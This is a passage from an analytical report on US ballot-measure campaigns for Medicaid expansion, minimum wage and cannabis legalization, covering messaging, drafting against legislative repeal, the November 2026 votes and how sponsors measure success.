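The Fairness Project tests different arguments on voters. KPBS reported that talking about bringing federal tax dollars home may win more votes for expansion than calling it a benefit program. The argument is that residents pay federal taxes whether or not their state expands Medicaid, so if it refuses, they help pay for coverage elsewhere. This is partly true, but Congress did not set aside a fixed sum for each state, so a new expansion increases federal spending and does not recover money already sent to other states.

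Oklahoma's campaign combined the tax argument with a warning about rural hospitals. In 2020, its supporters drove 1,400 miles in four days, handing out "Save our Rural Hospitals" signs in 21 cities. After each stop, the campaign quoted a local hospital chief or doctor on what expansion would do for that county's economy, according to the Oklahoma Hospital Association's *SQ 802 supporters travel to 21 cities to promote yes vote*. The state's associations of doctors and nurses also endorsed the measure, according to Ballotpedia's *Oklahoma Medicaid Expansion Initiative (2020)*.

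Schleifer and Hall were explaining their own organization's success, and neither offered an experiment that isolates the effect of a message. The group preferred winnable states, so its record at the time, 20 wins in 21 campaigns, may be due as much to where it campaigned as to its messages.

### Idaho's campaign

Idaho's campaign grew out of a school funding vote. In early 2017, Luke Mayville and two friends, Garrett and Emily Strizich, organized volunteers in their hometown of Sandpoint to save a third of the local school budget. They won with nearly two-thirds of the vote and then looked for a statewide cause, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The ballot revolt to bring Medicaid expansion to Trump country*.

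Consultants told them that getting on the ballot would cost at least $1 million. One advised them to raise money for a poll and use a good result to attract bigger donors. Instead, they used their 2017 motorhome tour to ask people in parking lots and at gas stations whether they could afford health care. They had no official petition yet, so they invited supporters to sign the vehicle with a marker. When the formal petition began, volunteer teams were forming in nearly half of Idaho's counties.

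Volunteers collected about three-quarters of the 75,000 signatures. Mayville says their drive cost less than $50,000, but that figure can't include all the paid work. According to the Center for Health Journalism article, the Fairness Project spent about $500,000 collecting signatures.

In Bonner County, which includes Sandpoint, more than 200 volunteers carried petitions for Medicaid expansion. Many of them later campaigned for it by writing to newspapers, talking to their neighbors and debating politicians on the radio. A majority of the county's voters supported expansion, though Trump had won there by 35 points in 2016.

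The campaign also recruited conservatives to speak for it. Its co-chair, Christy Perry, was a Republican state legislator who co-owned a gun shop and supported Trump. In KFF Health News' *Gun Store Owner Marshals Voters To Expand Medicaid In Idaho* (2018), she described Idaho as "a conservative, Christian and right-to-life state" and said expansion fit the state's values. The state hospital association considered Republican women essential to winning, and Perry was popular with them.

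Other supporters had practical reasons. Hall recalled that sheriffs expected expansion to reduce drug overdoses and help county finances. Chobani, a yogurt company that employs many people in Idaho, wanted coverage for its part-time workers. Governor Butch Otter, a Republican who had opposed expansion for six years, endorsed the measure and appeared in an advertisement for it with his wife. Schleifer said such endorsements create a "permission structure" that lets voters who have opposed a policy out of party loyalty change position without feeling like traitors.

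Campaign volunteers near Boise gave a one-minute pitch about the people without coverage and the federal money Idaho could gain. They left out the Affordable Care Act because, Perry said, "Obamacare has a negative connotation here." Opponents, including the state Republican Party, stressed Medicaid expansion's connection to the law and called the law a failure.

The campaign could not hide Medicaid expansion's connection to the Affordable Care Act while its opponents were advertising it, although critics could fairly object that voters should know which law they are joining. Learning about the connection did not necessarily change voters' minds. Norm Holm, a registered Republican, liked the pitch but did not know that expansion was part of the act. When a reporter told him, he said that if politicians couldn't get rid of the law, perhaps expansion would improve it.

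Oklahoma's campaign used nearly the same message as Idaho's and carried only seven counties, so the message alone can't explain Idaho's rural majority. Idaho had more than a year of volunteer organizing in small towns, a Republican governor's endorsement and a November election. Oklahoma voted in a summer primary during a pandemic. Comparing only these two states can't show how much each difference mattered.

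### Washington's strict cannabis law

Supporters of legal cannabis had a different problem in 2012, because many voters opposed prohibition but still disliked the drug. In a May 2011 poll in Washington State, 52% favored reform and 41% opposed it, but 48% had negative feelings about cannabis and only 24% had positive ones. These figures come from *Selling cannabis regulation* (Crick, Cooke and Bewley-Taylor, 2014), a study of the 2012 campaigns in Washington, Colorado and Oregon. Cooke worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington, which lent the Washington campaign its director, so the study is partly an insider's account.

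Strategists had learned from the defeat of California's 2010 legalization measure. A month before that vote, polls put support at 52%, but the measure received 46.5%. Rick Ridder, a consultant who worked on the Washington campaign, said women aged 30 to 50 had initially supported legalization but were easy for opponents to win over. These women worried about teenagers using cannabis and about impaired drivers, but liked the idea of spending cannabis taxes on schools.

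Washington's measure, Initiative 502, addressed these worries. It allowed sales only through licensed shops, which had to be at least 1,000 feet from schools and playgrounds and could not admit anyone under 21. It did not legalize home growing for recreational use. It made driving illegal for people aged 21 or over with more than five nanograms of THC, the main psychoactive ingredient in cannabis, per milliliter of blood, and for younger people with any THC in their blood.

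Washington's Initiative 502 imposed a 25% tax on each sale of cannabis, from grower to processor, processor to shop, and shop to customer. After certain fixed expenses, half of the revenue would go to the state's basic health plan, 15% to preventing drug abuse, 10% to cannabis education and only 18.25% to the general fund. The state's budget office could not predict total revenue. It could be zero if the federal government suppressed the market, or up to $1.9 billion over five years if it did not, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Initiative Measure 502* (2012).

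The campaign chose its messengers as cautiously as its text. Sponsors included Seattle's city attorney, Pete Holmes, and a former federal prosecutor, John McKay. Television advertisements featured former police officials and mothers. The campaign ran polls while the advertisements aired and found that the law enforcement messages had the greatest effect.

Reason's *Inside the Internecine Battle Over Washington State's Marijuana Ballot Measure* reported that some of the fiercest opposition came from people who wanted cannabis to be legal. Steve Sarich, who had a medical cannabis business, argued that because THC can remain in the body for up to 30 days, a patient who used cannabis regularly might exceed the limit while sober. Sensible Washington, which had tried to pass a broader measure, objected that cannabis would remain in Schedule I under state law. It also objected to requiring growers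 and sellers to send their fingerprints to the FBI, since they would be confessing to a federal crime.

The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, reported that sponsors hoped the driving limit would weaken the criticisms opponents had used against legalization in other states. In another article, The Stranger agreed with the patients that there was little scientific evidence for the limit and that some of them could exceed it without being impaired. Holmes replied that arrests for driving under the influence of cannabis would not increase.

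The campaign's director, Alison Holcomb, called her approach "incrementalism not idealism." She compared it to accepting domestic partnerships for same-sex couples before winning marriage. She accused Sarich of protecting his business, which he denied. Cydney Moore of Sensible Washington complained that national groups were willing to sacrifice people in her state to send the rest of the country a message.

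The dispute is partly about whether Washington's measure needed its concessions to win. It passed with 55.7% of the vote. On the same day, Colorado approved a looser law, which allowed home growing and set no THC limit for drivers, with 55.3%. Barack Obama received 56% in Washington and about 51% in Colorado, so Colorado's measure did better relative to the Democratic vote. That suggests the driving limit was not essential. But the limit may have helped keep police and health groups from fighting the measure, and may also have lost votes among young people.

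Both campaigns compared cannabis with alcohol, but for different purposes. The ACLU of Washington wanted the state to control cannabis much as it controlled hard liquor. Colorado's measure was called the Regulate Marijuana Like Alcohol Act, and its supporters also argued that cannabis was the safer drug. Crick and colleagues found that this claim did not rank high among voters' concerns. Campaigners kept the claim because Coloradans had been debating it for years, and they added more conventional promises about tax revenue and police priorities. One of their television advertisements focused on taking money from Mexican drug cartels.

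Oregon's 2012 campaign had less money and organization than either of these and did not base its messages on polls. Its measure lost.

### Turnout and candidates

Political parties have long hoped that a popular measure would help their candidates on the same ballot. *Wedge Issues on the Ballot* (Taylor, 2006) described the popular belief that bans on same-sex marriage in 11 states had helped reelect George W. Bush in 2004 by drawing conservatives to the polls. Some Democrats expected minimum wage measures to do the same for them in 2006. Missouri's measure received 76% of the vote on the day Claire McCaskill narrowly defeated a Republican senator, but Democrats did well nationally that year, so she might have won without the measure.

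De la Fuente and Bhandari looked for such an effect in their ten states by comparing each election that included a wage measure with the previous election of the same kind, such as 2014 with 2010. Turnout was 53% of eligible voters both times, and the Democratic share of the vote fell by less than two points across 80 contests. They did not compare these changes with trends in states that had no wage measure, so they could have missed a small benefit. But their results do not support the large effect that some Democrats had predicted. In a 2015 poll they cite, only 2% of voters named the minimum wage as their most important issue.

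A pay increase can affect turnout after workers receive it. In *More Money, More Turnout?*, White and Markovich matched the wages of New York City employees to voting records and compared workers who benefited from a higher minimum wage with those who did not. The increase raised turnout among low-paid workers by several percentage points. New York's increases did not come from a ballot measure, so the study can't show whether voting on the minimum wage brings people to the polls.

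Hall said there was little scientific research on whether ballot measures help candidates. In her view, a measure can help a Democrat who openly campaigns for it, but it may not help one who stays silent about it. This creates a conflict for sponsors. If Republicans support a measure because they don't associate it with Democrats, a Democratic candidate who promotes it could reduce its support.

### California's 2024 defeat

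Measures can lose and still attract many Republicans. Oklahoma's wage measure, State Question 832, failed in June 2026 with 45% of the vote, 13 points more than Harris received there in 2024. Montana's 2018 Medicaid measure was a worse result for the crossover strategy, receiving 47% while Democratic Senator Jon Tester won reelection on the same ballot with 50%. The measure would have raised tobacco taxes, and tobacco companies paid for a large campaign against it.

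California's Proposition 32, which would have raised the minimum wage to $18, did even worse by this standard. It received 49.2% in November 2024, nine points less than Harris's 58% in the state. At least 15% of her voters must therefore not have voted for it, and the true share was higher because some Republicans voted yes. Randy Jeffs, a Republican from Irvine, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Proposition 32 was just rejected* (2024), that he had calculated that a full-time worker would earn about $37,440 a year at $18 an hour, and decided that slightly higher prices were acceptable.

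A year earlier, the measure had looked likely to pass. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) and the Berkeley IGS Poll, run by a University of California institute, tracked opinion among likely voters.

| Date | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | PPIC, on an $18 minimum wage in general | 67% |
| August 2024 | Berkeley IGS Poll | 52% |
| September 2024 | PPIC | 50% |
| October 7–15, 2024 | PPIC | 44% |
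| October 22–29, 2024 | Berkeley IGS Poll | 47% |
| November 5, 2024 | Election result | 49.2% |

The first drop partly reflects a change in the question, from a general policy to a specific proposal. The October poll in PPIC's *Californians and Their Government* (2024) had a margin of error of 3.7 points, so the apparent recovery afterward may not be real. The clearest change is among undecided voters. In August the Berkeley IGS Poll (2024) found 52% in favor, 34% opposed and the rest undecided. By election day the yes side had lost about three points and the no side had gained almost 17.

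Independents seem to have been part of this shift. In the August poll, about half of them supported the measure and one in three opposed it. In October, a majority of independents opposed it, while about two-thirds of Democrats were in favor, according to KQED's report on the PPIC survey.

Opponents focused on prices. In one of their advertisements, a grocery shopper said the measure would make things cost more, according to LAist's *How inflation concerns could doom California’s proposition to increase minimum wage*. Jane Kim of the Working Families Party, which supported the measure, said businesses had made this argument for 20 years but that it was more persuasive after a period of inflation. *Voters Reject Prop 32 to Raise Minimum Wage* (2024), published by CalChamber, a business association that helped lead the opposition, presents the result as a message to lawmakers about rising costs.

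Inflation alone can't explain the result, because Missouri and Alaska had experienced it too, and both approved a $15 minimum wage on the same day with 58% of the vote. California's measure had less to offer because the state's minimum was already going to rise from $16 to $16.50 in January, and many cities required more. Fast-food workers had won a $20 minimum that April, and health care workers were moving toward $25. These increases reduced the number of people who would gain from Proposition 32. The fast-food increase also gave opponents a recent example, since several restaurant chains had blamed it for higher prices. Supporters cited research that put the increase in menu prices at only about 3.7%.

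In the August poll, support was especially strong among voters with household incomes below $40,000. The county results could mislead a sponsor about which voters to pursue, because higher-income counties were more likely to support the measure. That pattern probably arose because the San Francisco Bay Area, where all nine counties voted yes, is both rich and liberal.

Proposition 32 also had very little campaign behind it. Joe Sanberg, an investor and anti-poverty activist, had spent $10 million to qualify it for the ballot and then closed its campaign account. He believed the idea would win voters without a campaign. By the time he gave about $100,000 in October, opponents had raised more than $700,000, a small sum for California that a modest yes campaign could have matched.

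In 2024, California's ballot listed the supporters and opponents of each measure for the first time. Sanberg declined to name any supporters for Proposition 32, so the ballot listed only the three business groups that opposed it. Mark Baldassare, who directs the PPIC survey, said voters are cautious about initiatives and want to know who is behind them. Idaho's campaign had shown conservative voters that its supporters included a sheriff, a governor and a gun shop owner.

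The measure lost by 1.6 points, so it would have passed if about one voter in 120 had switched sides. Inflation, the state's existing wage increases and the weak campaign could each have made that difference. Of these, the sponsor controlled only the campaign. The California Labor Federation had endorsed the measure, but its leader, Lorena Gonzalez, told Kuang (2024) that "this wasn't Labor's initiative and we played no role in the campaign."

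## Writing laws that survive legislatures, courts and repeal votes

The officials who must carry out a winning measure are often the same people who refused to adopt the policy. With that in mind, a sponsor can decide whether to propose a statute or an amendment (where the state allows both), how to pay for the policy, and how much to put in one measure.

### Four Medicaid statutes

Voters in Maine, Idaho, Utah and Nebraska expanded Medicaid by statute. Only Nebraska's sponsors could have written an amendment instead, because the other three states don't allow initiated amendments.

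Governor Paul LePage refused to carry out Maine's Medicaid expansion law. After a long legal fight, a judge ordered the state to adopt the necessary rules by December 5, 2018, according to Coleman, Nuzum and Hayes's *Medicaid Expansion Across the Country* (2019). Enrollment began only in January 2019, when LePage's successor, Janet Mills, took office and told her health department to act. By mid-February, more than 6,000 of the roughly 70,000 newly eligible people had enrolled.

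Utah's legislature replaced the state's Medicaid initiative before it took effect. The initiative would have covered adults up to 138% of the poverty level from April 2019, with a sales tax increase of 0.15 percentage points to pay the state's share. In February 2019 the governor signed a bill that stopped coverage at the poverty level, leaving out about 60,000 people. The smaller program cost the state more at first, because the federal government paid 90% of the cost only for a full expansion. Utah had to pay 32% while it asked for an exception. The bill kept the tax increase and provided for full expansion if federal officials refused the exception. They refused, and Utah extended coverage to 138% of the poverty level in January 2020.

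The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group, sued to overturn Idaho's measure and lost in the state supreme court. Legislators then kept the expansion but added a work requirement and an option for some people to stay on subsidized private insurance. Both changes needed federal permission, which the state never received, so coverage began in January 2020 largely as voters had approved it. Nebraska's legislature added no restrictions that year, but state officials took until October 2020 to begin coverage.

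Federal rules did as much to save the Utah and Idaho Medicaid expansion statutes as the sponsors' drafting did. Legislators could vote for a smaller or stricter program, but they needed federal approval to run it, and in Utah the higher federal match made full expansion cheaper for the state. Minimum wage laws have no similar protection from federal approval or funding rules.

### Three Medicaid amendments

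The program's three later wins, in Oklahoma, Missouri and South Dakota, were constitutional amendments. They set deadlines for the state to file its plans with the federal government and barred it from placing burdens on newly eligible patients that other Medicaid patients did not face.

South Dakota had two competing petitions in 2022, one for an amendment and one for a statute, and only the amendment went to a vote. KFF Health News reported that the amendment's campaign chose that form and wrote in deadlines because state legislators had blocked earlier ballot measures. In early 2017, for example, they repealed an anti-corruption statute less than three months after voters passed it.

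Coverage began on schedule in Oklahoma and South Dakota. In Missouri, legislators left expansion funding out of the 2021 budget, and Governor Mike Parson withdrew the plan the state had sent to federal officials. Three women who would have qualified for coverage sued. The state relied on a clause in Missouri's constitution that bars initiatives from appropriating money unless they also raise it. A trial judge agreed that the amendment was invalid because it would force the state to spend money without creating new revenue.

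The Missouri supreme court unanimously reversed that decision in *Doyle v. Tidball* (July 2021). The judges held that the amendment did not appropriate money, because legislators still set the Medicaid budget each year. But the budget legislators had just passed paid for the care of people eligible for Medicaid and did not exclude the new group, so the state had to enroll them on the same terms as everyone else. The ruling left open whether legislators could have written a budget that excluded them.

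| State | Form | Vote | Full expansion began | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Statute | November 2017 | January 2019 | 14 months |
| Idaho | Statute | November 2018 | January 2020 | 14 months |
| Utah | Statute | November 2018 | January 2020 | 14 months |
| Nebraska | Statute | November 2018 | October 2020 | 23 months |
| Oklahoma | Amendment | June 2020 | July 2021 | 12 months |
| Missouri | Amendment | August 2020 | October 2021 | 14 months |
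| South Dakota | Amendment | November 2022 | July 2023 | 8 months |

The average wait was 16 months for the statutes and 11 for the amendments. Nebraska accounts for much of that difference, and Missourians waited as long as people in Maine, Idaho and Utah. With only seven cases, the table is poor evidence that amendments shorten the wait. Their clearer advantage is that legislators could not rewrite the terms by passing a bill, as Utah's legislature did.

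Legislators can still ask voters to change an amendment. In 2024, South Dakota legislators put Amendment F on the ballot so that they could set work requirements for the expansion group. They needed a vote because the 2022 amendment had ruled out extra burdens. The only committee organized over the measure opposed it. By the time of a pre-election report, that committee had raised $470,000 and spent $250,000, with major donations from nonprofits that represent people with serious illnesses, according to Haiar's *Health-related nonprofits are funding opposition to the Medicaid work requirement ballot question*. Voters approved Amendment F by 236,410 to 184,829, or 56.1%, according to Ballotpedia's *South Dakota Medicaid Work Requirement Amendment (2024)*. Almost the same share had approved expansion two years earlier, so many South Dakotans must have wanted both.

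### Missouri's wage and sick leave law

In November 2024, 58% of Missouri voters approved Proposition A, a statute that raised the minimum wage to $13.75 in 2025 and $15 in 2026, then adjusted it annually for inflation. It also required employers to give workers an hour of paid sick leave for every 30 hours worked. Business groups challenged the result, and the state supreme court let it stand in April 2025. Workers began earning leave on May 1.

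Later that month the legislature passed a bill repealing the sick leave requirement and the inflation adjustments. Governor Mike Kehoe signed it in July, and it took effect on August 28, so the leave requirement lasted less than four months. Supporters argued that the leave rules were too costly for small businesses.

Legislators left the $15 wage alone. They may have judged that voters would notice losing a wage increase more than losing future inflation adjustments. But if prices rose by 3% a year, five annual adjustments would raise a $15 minimum to about $17.39.

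Proposition A's sponsors could have proposed a constitutional amendment instead of a statute, but they would have needed 60% more signatures. In six of its eight congressional districts, Missouri requires signatures equal to 8% of the vote for governor for an amendment and 5% for a statute. A statute was a reasonable choice at the time, because Missouri's 2018 wage statute had taken full effect without interference, but in hindsight an amendment would have been worth the extra signatures.

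Initiated statutes are better protected from legislative change in some other states. California's legislature generally can't change one without another popular vote unless the measure allows it. In Arizona, changes need a three-quarters vote in each chamber and must further the measure's purpose. A sponsor planning the same policy in several states may need a constitutional amendment in some but only a statute in others.

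### Montana's tobacco tax

Montana's legislature expanded Medicaid in 2015 under a law due to expire on June 30, 2019. By then the program had covered about 96,000 adults. The 2018 initiative would have removed the expiry date and raised taxes on all tobacco products to help pay for coverage.

A tobacco tax appeals to health campaigns because most voters don't pay it and it discourages smoking. But it also gave tobacco companies, which had plenty of money, a strong reason to fight the measure. Opponents spent $17.5 million and supporters $9.7 million, according to Coleman and colleagues, and the measure lost.

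Utah's initiative, which relied on the general sales tax, won on the same day. A sales tax spreads its cost across the whole population, so no industry had as much at stake. Still, the tax may not fully explain Montana's result. Montanans already had expansion, and anyone who disliked the tax could vote no and hope that legislators would renew the program anyway. Legislators renewed it for six years in 2019 and removed the expiry date in 2025, so the people Montana's campaign was trying to protect kept their coverage even though the campaign lost the vote.

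The three later Medicaid amendments proposed no tax, so opponents had none to campaign against. But this left funding to legislators, and Missouri's tried to withhold it. Sponsors have to choose between defending a tax during the campaign and fighting legislators for money afterward. For Medicaid, the funding fight was easier to win because the state's share was only 10% and a court could order officials to enroll people. Leaving out a tax would be riskier for a new program that depended entirely on state money.

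### South Dakota's cannabis amendment

In 2020 South Dakotans approved Amendment A, which legalized adult-use cannabis. The measure also required the legislature to pass laws on medical cannabis and on hemp, a form of the plant with very little THC. A county sheriff and the head of the state highway patrol sued, with Governor Kristi Noem's support.

Their case relied on a 2018 amendment, referred by the legislature and approved by voters, that limited each future constitutional amendment to one subject. A trial judge struck down Amendment A in February 2021, and the state supreme court upheld her ruling 4–1 that November in *Thom v. Barnett*. The majority found that the measure covered at least three subjects: adult-use cannabis, medical cannabis and hemp. Voters could not support medical cannabis or a hemp industry without also voting to legalize recreational use. The dissenting justice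 considered the measure a single plan for regulating the cannabis plant.

Both readings are defensible, so a lawyer can't say with confidence how broadly judges will define a "subject". That makes such rules dangerous for sponsors, who in this case learned the answer a year after they had won.

The medical clause was also largely unnecessary. On the same day, about 70% of South Dakotans voted for a separate statute that legalized medical cannabis, and that law survived. The sponsors presumably wanted constitutional protection in case the legislature repealed the statute, but including the clause helped to invalidate the whole amendment. They later tried to legalize adult use by statute, but the 2020 vote remains the only one in the state's history in which a majority supported it.

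Nebraska's medical cannabis campaign met the same problem before the vote. The state supreme court removed its 2020 measure from the ballot for covering more than one subject. The sponsors then split the proposal into two measures, one protecting patients and the other regulating sales. They had to run two petitions at once, and in 2022 they didn't collect enough valid signatures for either. Both measures qualified in 2024 and passed with 71% and 67% of the vote.

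### The votes of November 2026

In November 2026, voters in several states decided whether to undo earlier initiatives or change the rules for future ones. The South Dakota figures below are uncertified counts from all precincts, taken from KOTA Radio's *Statewide Amendment Results* (2026). Idaho's early count comes from Angell's *Idaho Voters Reject Ballot Measure* (2026), the Massachusetts count from NORML, and the other results from Sabino's *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States* (2026).

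| Measure | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota, Amendment I | End Medicaid expansion if the federal match fell below 90% | Rejected, 56% to 44% |
| Massachusetts, Question 8 | Repeal the legal adult-use cannabis market | Rejected, about 3 to 1 with over 80% counted |
| Idaho, HJR 4 | Let only the legislature legalize cannabis and other drugs | Rejected, 72% to 28% with about 16% counted |
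| South Dakota, Amendment L | Require 60% for constitutional amendments | Rejected, 58% to 42% |
| North Dakota | Require 60% for constitutional amendments | Rejected by a double-digit margin |
| Utah | Require 60% for initiatives that raise taxes | Rejected by a double-digit margin |
| California | Raise the threshold for some constitutional amendments | Behind on November 5, with counting under way |
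| Missouri, Amendment 6 | Make the initiative a fundamental right | Approved by 20 points |
| Montana, CI-133 | Make the initiative a fundamental right | Approved by 30 points |

**Medicaid in South Dakota.** Amendment I would have changed nothing immediately, since the federal match was still 90%. Its supporters wanted to avoid future costs, and estimated that every ten percentage points shifted to the state would cost it about $36 million more a year, according to DeCock's *Poll* (2026). A cut in the match to 70% would therefore have tripled the state's share, adding about $72 million a year. Lieutenant Governor Tony Venhuizen and two legislators argued that coverage for "able-bodied, working-age adults" should not come ahead of schools, law enforcement and nursing homes.

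A coalition that included AARP South Dakota, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association opposed the measure. Its chair, Deb Fischer-Clemens, objected that even a small reduction in the match could end coverage for more than 30,000 people. The coalition also said that expansion helped keep rural hospitals open. Utah's replacement law contains the kind of trigger Fischer-Clemens warned about. Utah's legislature could enact one by statute, whereas South Dakota's had to ask voters.

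Officials disagreed about what Amendment I would do. Will Mortenson, its legislative sponsor, said it would only allow lawmakers to consider ending expansion if federal funding fell. Attorney General Marty Jackley, also a Republican, concluded that it would end coverage automatically, and he began the ballot title by saying that it "repeals expanded Medicaid coverage." Mortenson called this "100% inaccurate." But he had not read the wording until a reporter asked him about it, and Jackley's office had received no comments on its published draft, according to South Dakota Searchlight's *South Dakota ballot measure could auto-repeal Medicaid expansion* (2026).

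The measure lost by the same margin that expansion had won by in 2022. Tim Rave, a Republican former legislator who leads the state's hospital association, said the result showed that most South Dakotans still supported expansion and "just don't want to mess with it," as quoted in Dakota Free Press' *Health Care Lobbyists to Legislature* (2026).

Jackley's title may have helped defeat Amendment I, because even voters willing to give lawmakers more flexibility could have objected to the word "repeals." Confusion is a less convincing explanation. In the October poll that DeCock reported, about a third of likely voters were undecided on Amendment I, and about as many on a proposed trust fund for unclaimed property. If undecided voters had simply voted no, both measures should have struggled, but the trust fund passed with 61%.

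Party loyalty can't explain the defeat either. The political scientist Julia Hellwege told Wetsch that early results suggested a fairly partisan split, with Republicans tending to vote yes and Democrats no. But South Dakota is so Republican that Amendment I could lose by 12 points only if many Republicans voted no.

**Cannabis in Massachusetts.** Massachusetts legalized adult-use cannabis by statute in 2016 with 54% of the vote. The next year the legislature raised the maximum tax on sales from 12% to 20% but left the legal market in place. A decade later, only about a quarter of voters wanted to repeal the law. Hasse's *How to Lose 3 to 1 and Call It a Win* (2026), an opinion piece in the cannabis magazine High Times, reports that Smart Approaches to Marijuana, whose political arm had helped pay for the repeal campaign, celebrated winning more than half a million votes and called the result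 a beginning.

By 2026 Massachusetts had shops, jobs and tax revenue that repeal would have taken away. This is an advantage for a law's defenders, though national opinion had also moved toward legalization since 2016.

Idaho had no legal cannabis market to defend. *Idaho Voters Defeat Constitutional Amendment* (Winger, 2026) described HJR 4 as a limit on the initiative process. Many voters may have seen it that way too, so a vote against it was not necessarily a vote for legal cannabis.

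### Fights over the initiative itself

South Dakota's Amendment L was the legislature's third attempt in eight years to raise the threshold for constitutional amendments. Voters had rejected a 55% requirement in 2018, with 54% against, and a broader 60% requirement in June 2022, with 67% against, according to Heidelberger's *Voters Nix Two Legislative Attacks on Direct Democracy* (2026).

John Hughes, the legislator who sponsored Amendment L, argued that a constitution should be harder to change than ordinary law, and that Medicaid expansion and legal cannabis did not belong in one. The principle is sensible, and many democracies follow it. But ballot measure sponsors in South Dakota turned to amendments partly because the legislature had repealed a statute that voters passed. Making amendments harder to pass without protecting voter-passed statutes from repeal would have left voters with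 no secure way to make a law.

A local committee called L-No ran the campaign against the measure. State filings showed it had raised more than $2.2 million by late October. The Fairness Project gave $1.697 million of this and the National Education Association, a teachers' union, gave $500,000, according to a press release from the measure's supporters, published by South Dakota War College in *L No Campaign’s Dark Money Exposed* (2026). The supporters' committee reported $47,459. By two weeks before the vote, L-No had spent more than $1.5 million on advertising, as Ryan reported in *Amendment L Opposition Spends $1.5 Million on Ads* (2026).

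L-No's advertisements said that "out-of-state billionaires" were pushing the amendment, although nearly all of L-No's own money came from Washington, D.C. Hughes demanded that broadcasters take the advertisements off the air. L-No's spokesman, Zach Nistler, said they made a broader point about how expensive campaigns would become under a higher threshold. The amendment's supporters had one indirect link to a billionaire. A lobbyist for the Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative think tank whose largest donors in 2022 included a foundation led by the billionaire Richard Uihlein, had testified for the resolution that put Amendment L on the ballot. The lobbyist said the think tank had given the campaign nothing, according to South Dakota Searchlight's *Money begins to flow in fight over threshold* (2026).

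Amendment L would have had a mixed effect on Medicaid. The 2022 expansion, which won 56% of the vote, would have failed under a 60% rule. But once the expansion was in the constitution, the same rule would have protected it, because legislators would have needed 60% of voters to agree to remove it. Amendment F, which opened the way to work requirements in 2024, would also have fallen short. An organization that cared only about keeping South Dakota's expansion might have welcomed Amendment L, but the Fairness Project also had future campaigns to consider.

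In Utah, the proposed threshold would have covered measures like the 2018 Medicaid initiative, which included a tax increase and won with only 53% of the vote. Voters sometimes accept such rules. Florida's 60% requirement passed with less than 58%, and Arizona voters approved the same requirement for tax measures in 2022 with 50.7%.

Missouri and Montana voters went further than rejecting a restriction by adopting amendments that call the initiative and referendum "fundamental" rights. Judges normally uphold a petition rule if the state has a reasonable purpose for it, but they apply strict scrutiny to rules that restrict fundamental rights. The state must then show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts the right no more than necessary. Derek Clinger, a legal scholar quoted in Sabino's *To Protect Direct Democracy, Two States Are Mulling a New Approach* (2026), called this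 "the highest level of constitutional protection." A sponsor could use this standard to challenge Montana's filing fee, the highest in the country, or rules like the ones Florida imposed in 2025.

Missouri's Amendment 6 also prevents the legislature from repealing laws passed by initiative, according to a headline by Winger. The amendment came 16 months after Governor Kehoe signed the repeal of the sick leave law.

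These protections depend on the judges who apply them. Both states' supreme courts had already ruled against officials who interfered with initiatives, and supporters proposed the amendments partly because they feared future courts would be less friendly. Clear text makes it harder, but not impossible, for a hostile judge to side with the state.

Hannah Ledford, by then the Fairness Project's executive director, said voters had "overwhelmingly" told politicians no. The results support her claim for measures that go to a popular vote, but Florida's legislature tightened its petition rules through an ordinary bill, which voters had no chance to reject.

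### What defense costs

A sponsor that plans only for the election on its own measure will underestimate the cost of a law. South Dakota's Medicaid expansion faced two referred measures within four years of passing, and Amendment L was on the ballot alongside the second. The Fairness Project also had other laws to defend in 2026. It had given nearly $12 million to fight a measure that would repeal abortion rights in Missouri, according to the press release from Amendment L's supporters.

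The earlier cost example for a small state assumed $0.5 million for defense. If defense instead costs the $2.2 million that L-No raised, the expected cost per person helped rises from $190 to about $240. This is still cheap for health coverage, but an organization with seven such laws could spend much of its budget defending them.

### A drafting checklist

Each protection below has a cost in money, votes or flexibility.

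| Drafting choice | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Write an amendment where the state allows one | Repeal or rewriting by an ordinary bill, as in Utah in 2019 and Missouri in 2025 | More signatures, twice as many in South Dakota; a 60% vote in Florida; another statewide vote to correct any mistake |
| Put start dates and filing deadlines in the text | Delay by a governor or agency | Little to write, but a lawsuit to enforce if officials ignore them |
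| Ban extra conditions on the people covered | Restrictions added later | Less room to adjust the program, and a clause for legislators to attack at a later election, as with Amendment F |
| Include a broad tax | A refusal to fund the policy | Some votes, and a higher threshold in states such as Arizona; legislators may keep the tax and shrink the program |
| Tax a single industry | A refusal to fund the policy | A rich opponent; tobacco companies and their allies spent $17.5 million in Montana |
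| Include no tax | A campaign against the tax | A possible budget fight and lawsuit, as in Missouri in 2021 |
| Keep to one narrow subject | A court striking down the whole measure | Useful provisions left out, or a second petition to pass them |
| Comment on the draft ballot title | Wording that misstates the measure or puts voters off | A few hours of a lawyer's time, and more if the dispute goes to court |
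| Set aside money for later elections | Repeal measures and higher thresholds | Less money for new campaigns; L-No raised $2.2 million for one vote in a small state |

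## Measuring what the programs achieved

A sponsor can judge its success by how many ballot measures pass, how many of the resulting laws stay in force, how many people those laws reach, or what they change outside the states that voted. The first is the easiest to measure but the least informative.

### Wins and working laws

In 2022, the Fairness Project's *People-Powered Ballot Measures Help Fulfill the ACA's Promise* reported 23 wins in 24 campaigns. The group won nine of 11 campaigns in the 2023–24 cycle, bringing its total since 2016 to 39 wins, according to its *Ballot Measures Ushered in Massive Wins for Abortion Rights and Working Families*.

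A sponsor could reach such a win rate without changing any votes. Suppose a policy would pass in ten of 20 states regardless of campaigning, and polls predict the result correctly 90% of the time. Polls would predict a win in nine of the ten states where the policy would pass and in one where it would fail. A sponsor that campaigned only in those ten states would win 90% of its campaigns.

Sponsors and donors favor likely winners. Florida, for example, has never counted as a loss for the Fairness Project because the group paused its work there. Still, a sponsor that persuades no voters can be essential if the vote would not have happened without its money.

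The 39 wins also include city ordinances and defeats of other people's measures. The Fairness Project helped qualify a paid sick leave measure in San Antonio in 2018 and lists the resulting ordinance as covering more than 350,000 workers. A judge blocked the ordinance in 2019 before it took effect, and an appeals court upheld the block. Michigan's legislature adopted a sick leave initiative in September 2018, which kept it off the ballot, and then weakened it that December. The state supreme court ruled in 2024 that adopting and then weakening the initiative in this way was unconstitutional.

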